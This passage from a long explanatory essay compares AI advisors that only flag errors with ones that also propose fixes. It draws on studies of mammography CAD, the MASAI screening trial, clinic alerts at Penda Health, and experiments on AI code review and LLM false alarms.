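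A high weight on advice can be justified. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. They cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI a weight of about 0.54. If an AI is much more accurate than the person using it, even 0.54 may be too low.

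The pathologists did better overall with the AI. In a statistical model that treated each final answer as a weighted average of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, a pathologist whose first estimate had been right accepted a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

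Rosbach and colleagues had no group that saw only a flag, and the weight of advice would be hard to calculate for such a group because a message such as "your estimate may be too low" contains no number to use as A. A flag can still anchor people. For example, reviewers may focus too much on a line of code that an AI has marked. A category suggestion on a mammogram is closer to the pathologists' percentage, because the radiologist can adopt it.

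One solution would be to have the AI make the same estimate for all participants but show it to only half of them. Suppose it estimates 50% for an image that a pathologist has put at 30%. One group would read "your estimate may be too low", and the other would read "the AI estimates 50%". The researchers could measure how far each group moved toward 50%, then repeat the test with images where the AI was wrong. If the flag helped people tell when the AI was right, it would move them about as far as the number did when the AI was right and much less than the number did when it was wrong. If the flag moved them less in both cases, it would only be weaker advice.

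None of the studies above separates these two effects cleanly. Adam and colleagues varied the advice but had no agreed right answer for each call, and Poulidis and colleagues had right answers but almost no wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder had both right answers and wrong advice, but they tested only a small number of pilots, using displays that couldn't give explanations. A written diagnosis from a current language model could be much more persuasive than a one-line flag, so people may well defer to it more than the hotline participants deferred to flags in 2021.

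## Whether flags help doctors catch errors: mammography and clinic alerts

People may defer less to a flag than to a recommendation, but a flag is useful only if it helps them find errors they would otherwise miss. Much of the evidence on this comes from mammography, where American radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) since the Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998.

A radiologist using computer-aided detection (CAD) first reads the breast X-rays in the usual way. The software then marks places that look suspicious, and the radiologist looks at these again before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that designers intended the marks to stop readers from overlooking a possible cancer, not to help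 them interpret what they find.

A CAD mark is therefore like a mark on cell B15 of the festival's budget with no text beside it. The main information it leaves out is how suspicious the place is. Proposing a remedy would add little, because a radiologist who thinks a place is suspicious enough will recall the woman anyway.

CAD spread quickly once insurers paid for it. In 2001, American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

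### Why most marks are false

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 50 of them have cancer. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 45 of the 50 cancers. It also flags 10% of the 9,950 women without cancer, which is 995 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No cancer | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Chance of cancer | 4.3% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

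Only about one flag in 23 is right, and only about one unflagged woman in 1,800 has cancer. A radiologist who uses this software for a year will learn to doubt its marks but trust it when it marks nothing.

Early CAD was much less specific than this. The product that Alberdi and colleagues studied, R2 ImageChecker, had a sensitivity of around 90% in one earlier evaluation, but it put an average of two marks on each woman's images. In their own test set, it left only 27% of the normal cases unmarked. With 90% sensitivity and 27% specificity, it would flag 45 women with cancer and about 7,260 without. A flagged woman's chance of having cancer would be 0.6%, barely higher than the 0.5% for all women, while an unflagged woman's would be 0.2%. (This ignores the location of the marks, which also tells the radiologist something.)

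Lehman and colleagues similarly calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD raises radiologists' sensitivity by 20%, which means one extra cancer found for every 1,000 women screened. To find that cancer, the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

### CAD in everyday practice

CAD looked useful in tests on selected images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had cancers that the original screening missed. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. If both changes carried over to the 10,000 women above, radiologists would find 5 more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. Those extra recalls are easy to overlook in a test where a quarter of the women have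 cancer.

Two large American studies then looked at ordinary screening. The first covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities from 1998 through 2002, and seven facilities adopted CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it.

| | Seven facilities before CAD | The same facilities with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
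|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, biopsies increased by about 20% while the rate of cancers found barely changed. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. Defenders of CAD could argue that these radiologists were still learning to use it.

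Lehman and colleagues tested that objection by leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results didn't change. CAD didn't improve accuracy on any measure. It did increase detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so it's unclear how much the women benefited.

Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. Neither study randomized the use of CAD, so differences between facilities could have hidden a small benefit, but probably not one large enough to justify the more than $400 million a year that CAD cost.

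### Taking an unmarked area as clear

If radiologists could ignore CAD's bad marks, the marks would waste their time but wouldn't lower their sensitivity. Alberdi and colleagues looked for a reason why CAD might lower sensitivity. They started from a British trial in which 50 professionals read 180 cases with and without CAD, which made no significant difference on average. That trial included few cancers that CAD had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. The set had 30 cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them, either by leaving the images unmarked or by marking the wrong place.

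Twenty readers judged the mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and identified 52% of the cancers, while 19 other readers judged the same mammograms without CAD and identified 68%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, when CAD had marked nothing on the images, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancer cases for further tests, compared with 54% for readers without it. When CAD had marked the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%.

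The two groups contained different people, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also recalled slightly fewer healthy women and fewer correctly marked cancers, though neither difference was significant. They may have been a little more reluctant to recall anyone, but that wouldn't easily explain why the gap was widest for the blank images.

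Another study also found that the software barely helped doctors identify the cancers it marked and made them more likely to miss the ones it didn't. Patient Care reports that doctors identified 82.7% of the cancers the software marked when working without it and 83.1% when working with it. Of the cancers the software missed, they identified 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. A reader who sees no marks may search the image less thoroughly. Or the reader may notice something odd, see that CAD hasn't marked it, and decide it's harmless. In the second case the reader uses CAD as a diagnostic tool, which it wasn't designed to be. Telling readers to search the whole image before checking CAD's marks would help with the first problem but not the second.

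The readers didn't seem to notice how badly CAD was doing. Only ten of the twenty answered a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as many this time. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. To a reader, a tool that makes fewer marks because it is missing cancers looks much like one that has become more accurate.

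### The best readers lost the most

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the British trial, in which CAD had appeared to have no effect. They measured each reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled without CAD minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then estimated how CAD changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of skill and difficulty.

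CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or roughly 13 fewer correct decisions out of about 90.

The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and six readers is a small group. Also, people who score unusually well once tend to do less well the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues don't think this explains the result, because a reader's skill score was not significantly related to sensitivity (p = 0.08), but this is weak evidence. The finding is best treated as a reason to check whether CAD harms good readers.

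Their figures on the software itself are easier to interpret.

| Share of cancers identified | Easier cancers | Harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled readers, without CAD | 90% | 29% |
| Most skilled readers, without CAD | 92% | 40% |
| CAD alone | 82% | 27% |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) tended to miss the same cancers that human readers missed, so it usually left no mark on the hard cases where a reader needed one. A second checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first checker's, so a less accurate tool that found different cancers might have helped more.

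### Showing how suspicious a place is

CAD software calculated how suspicious each region looked, but the display usually showed only whether a region was marked. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) tested an interactive alternative that hid the marks and their scores until the reader asked about a region (Medical Xpress, *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection*, 2013).

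The researchers scored how well readers located cancers without raising too many false alarms. The average score was 0.57 without help, and ordinary marks left it unchanged. With the interactive system it rose to 0.62 (p = 0.009). Readers had already noticed the places they asked about, so the system must mostly have helped them judge what they had seen rather than find what they had overlooked. Many misses in mammography may therefore be errors of judgment, which a mark alone does little to correct.

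The interactive system added a score and waited for the reader to ask. Waiting spared readers most of the false marks and kept them from treating an unmarked image as clear before they had searched it. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

Software can also suggest an overall assessment. American radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale from 1 for a negative result to 5 for a strong suspicion of cancer, with 0 for images that need a further look. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions made readers at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced readers' accuracy fell most. Radiologists can copy a wrong category, but after seeing a wrong mark they still have to grade the image themselves. A tool that grades every image always gives the reader some output, but a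 wrong "negative" can reassure them at least as much as a missing mark.

Giving doctors more information doesn't reliably help either. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Alex Moehring, describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists saw an AI's probability estimates for chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of them, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the estimates were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

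Moehring gives two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Suppose a faint shadow has already made a radiologist slightly doubtful, and the AI then reports a 40% chance of pneumonia because of that shadow. A radiologist who treats the estimate as a second reason for doubt counts the shadow twice.

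### The MASAI trial

Modern AI has done much better in screening than early CAD. The strongest evidence comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round.

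| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than those without it, did 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. These results are far better than early computer-aided detection (CAD) achieved in practice.

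The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did achieve its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be cancers that standard screening would have caught in a later round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping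 anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which is encouraging. About 40% of the additional invasive cancers (21 of 53) were also of types with a poorer prognosis than the most common type.

Results from later rounds would help settle this. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists commenting on the trial note that it covered only one round of screening, and that American mammograms usually have only one reader, so the comparison with double reading may not apply in the United States. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the only randomized evidence of higher detection comes from one country and one AI system.

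### What the marks contributed

The MASAI trial used the output of its AI system, Transpara, in four ways, so it didn't test marks alone. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Part of the method | How it worked | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 | Changes how many people look |
| Risk score | Radiologists could see the score from the start | A graded verdict |
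| Marks | For scores of 8 to 10, radiologists turned on marks at the end of their reading, each with its own score from 1 to 98 | A flag with a graded verdict |
| Recall instruction | Radiologists were to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives | A recommendation |

Triage saved most of the work, but it probably wasn't the reason more cancers were found. It removed the second reader for more than 90% of the women, which by itself should lower detection unless the lighter workload left radiologists more alert. The improvement therefore probably came from the scores, the marks, the instruction or some combination of them.

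Hernström and colleagues intended the risk scores to give radiologists what they call a "beneficial bias". A high score was meant to make radiologists more careful not to miss a cancer, and a low score to make them slower to recall a healthy woman. A strictly flag-only advisor would not influence radiologists this way. Radiologists saw the marks last, so that they would first search the images themselves. In one of the trial's cases, a mark highlighted a mass that turned out to be a 5-millimeter invasive cancer.

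Radiologists used their own judgment in applying the recall instruction, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group. Most of the others presumably looked like obvious false positives to them. If the radiologists hadn't been free to overrule the AI, they would have recalled more healthy women.

Other trials combined fewer of these features. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, so unmarked areas couldn't reassure them. A case with a high enough AI score went to a discussion meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Hernström and colleagues report that two earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which mainly used AI to send extra cases for review, found only 4–5% more cancers. They suggest that MASAI's larger increase may come from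 showing radiologists the AI's information while they read, or from using different software.

South Korea's national screening program, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, provides a closer test of modern CAD without triage. Among 24,543 women, radiologists found 140 cancers with AI-based CAD and 123 without it, an increase of 13.8%, with no significant difference in recalls. The women weren't randomly assigned to different kinds of screening, and modern CAD can attach scores to its marks, so the results don't isolate the effect of marks alone either. They suggest that pointing out suspicious places can help radiologists find cancers when the software is good.

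Radiologists may also need time to learn how far to trust such a tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives MASAI's interim results for the first 80,033 women, among whom radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. The final gain was 29%, which implies a gain of around 60% among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from seeing which recalled women had cancer. The jump could also be chance, since there were so few cancers in the last part of the trial.

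### Alerts during a clinic visit

A mark on an image flags one narrow kind of error, but a general clinic needs a tool that can detect a missing test, an unlikely diagnosis or an unsafe prescription. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes such a tool at Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had already tried rule-based software, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of problems its clinicians faced.

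Penda then built AI Consult on a large language model. In the first version, clinicians asked for feedback on the current visit. It seemed promising for safety, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Help on request commonly has this weakness, because clinicians who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask. Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background at set points, such as after the clinician recorded the patient's vital signs and main complaint, and to interrupt only when it detected a likely error. Clinicians who had the new version made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those who didn't.

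The redesign changed when AI Consult commented, however, and did not restrict it to flagging problems. In a clinic, flagging a problem often amounts to suggesting a fix anyway. "No malaria test recorded for this child with a fever" is worded as a flag, but any clinician will read it as advice to order the test. "This diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms" leaves the next step much more open. The study therefore supports interrupting clinicians about likely errors, but it doesn't show that withholding the fix makes the interruption more useful.

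Clinicians who know that an AI checks every visit in the background may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment seemed to do. This risk doesn't arise when the AI checks only on request. Penda's tool has to catch enough errors to make up for any that clinicians miss because they feel reassured.

### Poor detection or too little advice

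Poor detection seems to be the main reason early CAD failed. More forceful advice from the same software would have made things worse. If radiologists had followed an instruction to recall every woman whose images R2 ImageChecker marked, they would have recalled about 73% of the healthy women in Alberdi and colleagues' test set. Radiologists could work with such software only because they were free to dismiss its marks, even if some worried about being sued for ignoring one. The Korean results also suggest that marks become useful when the software improves.

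But some of the damage came from withholding information. In 2013, the interactive system helped readers when ordinary marks did not, which suggests that the software of the time produced useful information that its usual display left out. Radiologists facing thousands of false marks need to know which ones deserve a second look, and they can't learn that from identical marks. MASAI's designers gave radiologists this information at several levels, although nobody has shown how much of the gain came from it.

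Early CAD did not show how suspicious each flag was, though, so its failure is a reason for a flag-only advisor to give its confidence in each flag and leave out the weakest ones. It is a weak argument for proposing fixes. The treasurer with 107 flagged formulas, only 8 of them faulty, would gain more from having the flags ranked by likelihood of error than from receiving 107 replacement formulas, 99 of them for formulas that were already right.

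## AI code review with and without proposed fixes

A proposed fix can add much more to code review than to mammogram reading. A programmer who learns that a function returns the wrong total still has to write the correction, and an AI can write it for them. Researchers can also test the correction by running it.

In code review, a colleague reads and comments on a programmer's change before it becomes part of the main program. An AI can also comment on the change, or draft a patch for a problem that a person has pointed out. A proposed fix may affect how the human reviewer works, and asking an AI for a fix may affect what it flags.

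### Reviewers look where the AI points

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs in Java or Python. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch, started others from a GPT-4 review that they could edit, and started the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared that list themselves but told the developers it came from an AI. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

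| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems kept from the starting review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the finished review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the finished review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

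Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it raised, on average, so their reviews were longer than those of developers working alone. But the longer reviews didn't include more of the planted problems. GPT-4 had found 42% of them, and the median for both groups of developers was 50%.

Many of GPT-4's additional findings were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional findings averaged 1.6.

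The AI's review also changed where developers looked. A typical review covered about as many lines in each condition, but developers who started from an AI's review mostly commented on the places it had already mentioned. As a result, different developers' reviews of the same program were more alike. This matters to a team that assigns two reviewers to a change, because the second is useful mainly for noticing what the first missed. If both start from the same AI review, they may read the same lines.

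The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flagging problems, because the AI reviews also suggested fixes. The researchers asked GPT-4 for "a detailed code review" and didn't tell it to leave fixes out. One comment on the list of planted problems pointed out that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16, then gave the corrected line of code. However, an advisor that flagged the problem and its location without proposing a fix would point to the same line, so withholding the correction probably wouldn't stop reviewers from anchoring on that line.

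Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers see the AI's comments only after they have inspected the code themselves. They didn't test this, but it follows the same reasoning as the MASAI trial, where radiologists turned on the AI's marks at the end of their reading.

Reviewers spread their attention unevenly even without an AI, and steering it can sometimes help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which the 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. They also cite one by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments from other reviewers helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Pointing at a line helps if the serious problem is there, but does harm if it draws reviewers away from a worse problem elsewhere.

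Neither kind of AI review saved time. The average review took 42 minutes without AI, 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 57 minutes with the complete list, although these differences weren't statistically significant. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was right. They were also no more confident in their finished reviews.

The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The best estimate is that GPT-4's review did not change the odds of reporting a planted problem, but the published standard error is consistent with anything from halving those odds to doubling them.

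GPT-4 is also a weak reviewer by current standards. The list of every planted problem was hypothetical in 2024, but for bugs in programs this short, it is probably a better guide than GPT-4's review to what an AI can supply now. Developers who had the list reported nearly all the planted problems, so better flags would clearly help people report more problems. The lack of any time saving may be harder to change, since people have to check good comments too.

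### Who checks the patch

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that leaves flagging problems to human reviewers. When a reviewer comments on a problem in the code, the AI drafts a patch to address it.

Meta first tested the tool in a randomized trial in October and November 2024, comparing reviews with patches from GPT-4o to reviews without patches. Changes with patches spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029), and reviewers spent over 5% more time looking at those changes.

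The delay came from reviewers checking the patches. Each patch appeared directly below the reviewer's comment, on the page where the reviewer decided whether to accept the author's change. Engineers told the researchers that this placement compelled them to vet any AI patch before accepting the change. They felt responsible for the patch because the AI had written it in response to their comment. Reviews took longer even when people only looked at the patches without approving or rejecting them.

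Much of the reviewers' work checking these patches was probably wasted, because code authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw. Reviewers were also less able than authors to judge whether a patch was worth having, since the author has to finish the change and may already have another fix in mind.

For a second trial, in November and December, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still open them, and authors saw them as before. Changes with patches spent only 0.4% longer in review than changes without them, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.86). Authors applied patches in response to 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, almost the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

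This arrangement is close to Fagan's rule for inspections, in which reviewers find errors and the author repairs them. Meta kept the rule for reviewers but helped authors with the repair. FFmpeg's maintainers had complained about getting bug reports without patches, and Meta's reviewers had the opposite problem. In both cases, the fix was most useful to the person who had to make the repair.

Google has a similar tool but asks reviewers to approve each AI fix before the author sees it. According to Maddila and colleagues, Google has reported how often reviewers approve the fixes, but not how much time this takes them. Requiring approval may protect authors from bad patches, but it also requires reviewers to do the extra checking that slowed Meta's reviewers.

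The Meta trials leave some doubt about how much collapsing the patches helped. A rough comparison of the published p-values suggests the difference between the two trials could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The trials also measured speed and didn't test whether the finished code was better. A reviewer who spends 5% longer because they are checking a patch may sometimes stop a bad one.

There is also no sign that the patches sped up the whole process. Meta wanted to help authors deal with comments more quickly, but the total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0% in the first trial (p = 0.095) and by 0.3% in the second (p = 0.67).

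### Asking for a fix can make an AI reject sound code

Asking an AI reviewer for fixes can affect the quality of its flags as well as the people who read them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models a written requirement and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

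Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one, so Jin and Chen could count false alarms and misses separately. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming tasks.

| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
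| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but the requests for an explanation and a fix affected them differently. Asking for an explanation accounted for about two thirds of GPT-4o's increase. For Gemini and Mistral, asking for an explanation slightly reduced false alarms, but also asking for a fix raised them above their original level. Llama's false alarms rose sharply when it was asked for an explanation and fell slightly when it was also asked for a fix.

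The longest prompt also reduced the share of buggy programs that the models accepted, from 11.5% to 7.9% across all models and tasks. The models had become stricter rather than worse at everything. That may suit a team that fears bugs far more than wasted work, but on HumanEval, GPT-4o raised 77 more false alarms and missed only four fewer buggy programs.

Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict first, so a model that answers without reasoning beforehand gave its verdict before writing any explanation or fix. Writing the fix therefore can't have changed its verdict. The request for a fix probably did, since a prompt with a step for correcting the code suggests that the code needs correcting.

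Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. In 48% of cases, the model claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Jin and Chen suggest making the model cite the part of the requirement the code violates and give a specific example of the failure. An advisor could do both without proposing a fix.

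### A replication with newer models and better labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, mostly small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also found that many of the supposedly correct programs were incorrect.

One set of tasks came with test code that never ran its own checks, so any program that loaded passed. Farrag removed or relabeled the faulty items this revealed, but later found that the audit had missed 79 programs that failed on valid inputs. A model that rejected one of those programs had found a real bug, but the scoring counted the rejection as a false alarm.

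| "Correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | – | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels after the audit | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels after checking disputed programs by hand or by counterexample | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |

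The newer models raised far fewer false alarms under the original scoring, and correcting the labels removed most of the remaining ones. The last row may be a little too favorable, because Farrag looked for hidden bugs mainly in programs the models had rejected. If some accepted programs are also faulty, the true false-alarm rates are slightly higher.

With the labels from the audit, asking for an explanation still raised the false-alarm rate by 3.4 percentage points, and asking for a fix as well raised it by another 1.9. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from asking for the explanation, which a good flag-only advisor would also give. In Jin and Chen's results, the increase was split about evenly between the two requests. Farrag doesn't report a separate figure for explanations with the final labels.

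The effect also seems to shrink as models improve. Farrag tested larger relatives of two of the models, using the labels from the audit. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false alarms by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and by 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash but only 2.1 for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

### False alarms and fixes in 100 programs

With Farrag's final labels, the models miss 1.0% of short buggy programs when they give only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also explain and fix.

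| Per 100 programs, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs flagged | 90 × 3.7% = 3.3 | 90 × 5.9% = 5.3 |
| Buggy programs flagged | 10 × 99.0% = 9.9 | 10 × 99.2% = 9.9 |
| Flags that are false | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None | 9.9 × 93.1% = 9.2 |

With the longer prompt, the team gets two more false alarms and about nine working fixes. The model also explains each rejection, and the AI models that Farrag used as judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for buggy programs identified the planted fault. The longer prompt is worthwhile unless dismissing a false alarm takes more than about four and a half times as much time as a working fix saves.

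The explanation and the proposed fix together add about two false alarms per 100 programs. A flag-only advisor would still explain its flags, so leaving out the fix would avoid only part of that increase. If the fix accounts for the same share of the increase as it did after the audit, it adds about 0.7 false alarms per 100 programs and the explanation adds the other 1.3. A team that chose the flag-only advisor would then avoid less than one false alarm but lose nine repairs.

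The trade-off gets worse when bugs are rare. With one buggy program in 100, the longer prompt produces 2.2 more false alarms and only 0.9 working fixes. A team whose code has few bugs might prefer to ask for a short verdict first, then an explanation and a fix only for the programs that the AI rejects. This two-step method should avoid suggesting to the model that every program needs correcting. Farrag mentions it but didn't test it.

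The 93.1% success rate also warrants some caution. On the two sets of tasks with the strongest tests, the rate was 85.1%. These were short, self-contained functions with written requirements. In a large project, a fix may have to fit unwritten conventions and code the model hasn't seen.

### Running the proposed fix

An AI that wrongly rejects a sound program usually also proposes a change to it. Farrag ran 121 such changes to programs with no known defect, and 35 of them (28.9%) broke the program or wouldn't run. In the example above, a developer who applied every fix without reading it would repair about nine programs and break one or two that had worked. A flag without a fix can also lead a developer to break sound code, but the developer has to write the harmful change.

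Running the fix can also expose a false alarm. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the AI's version on the same inputs. If both behave identically, or the AI's version fails where the original works, the filter overturns the AI's rejection. This cut the false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over their five models. The filter also let a few more buggy programs through, because some bugs don't show up on the inputs it tries.

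In Farrag's replication, the same filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs. In another 82 cases, the original program and the AI's version gave different answers. Farrag found that the written requirements supported the AI's version in 57 of those cases and the original in only 2, so the proposed fixes had exposed real bugs in the supposedly correct programs. This is good evidence that a proposed fix can help test whether a flagged problem is real.

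A flag-only advisor could also use this method. It could draft a fix in the background, run the code with and without it, drop the flags that fail the comparison, and show the user only the problem and an input that triggers it. The user would get better flags but still have to work out the fix. The main risk is that asking for a fix causes some of the false alarms that the filter then has to remove.

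An AI that can run code doesn't necessarily make this comparison. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent and let it run Python. The agent ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own replacement for the program, which tested whether the replacement worked but not whether the original was broken. The agent caught every bug but rejected 18.2% of the programs still labeled correct after the audit.

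### Which comments programmers act on

Researchers have also studied which AI comments lead to changes, since a fix has little value as a repair if nobody applies it. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined tools that post AI reviews on GitHub, where many programmers share and review code. Programmers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of comments from people.

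Comments that contained code did better. The table covers comments that raised a specific problem or suggestion.

| Comments that programmers acted on | Comments with no code | Comments that were mostly code |
|---|---|---|
| AI comments | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Human comments | 71.2% | 89.9% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that programmers can copy a block of code with little effort. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that adding code caused the difference. The most successful tool also attached its comments to specific lines and gave the model much more detailed instructions. Problems that are easy to illustrate with code may also be easier to fix.

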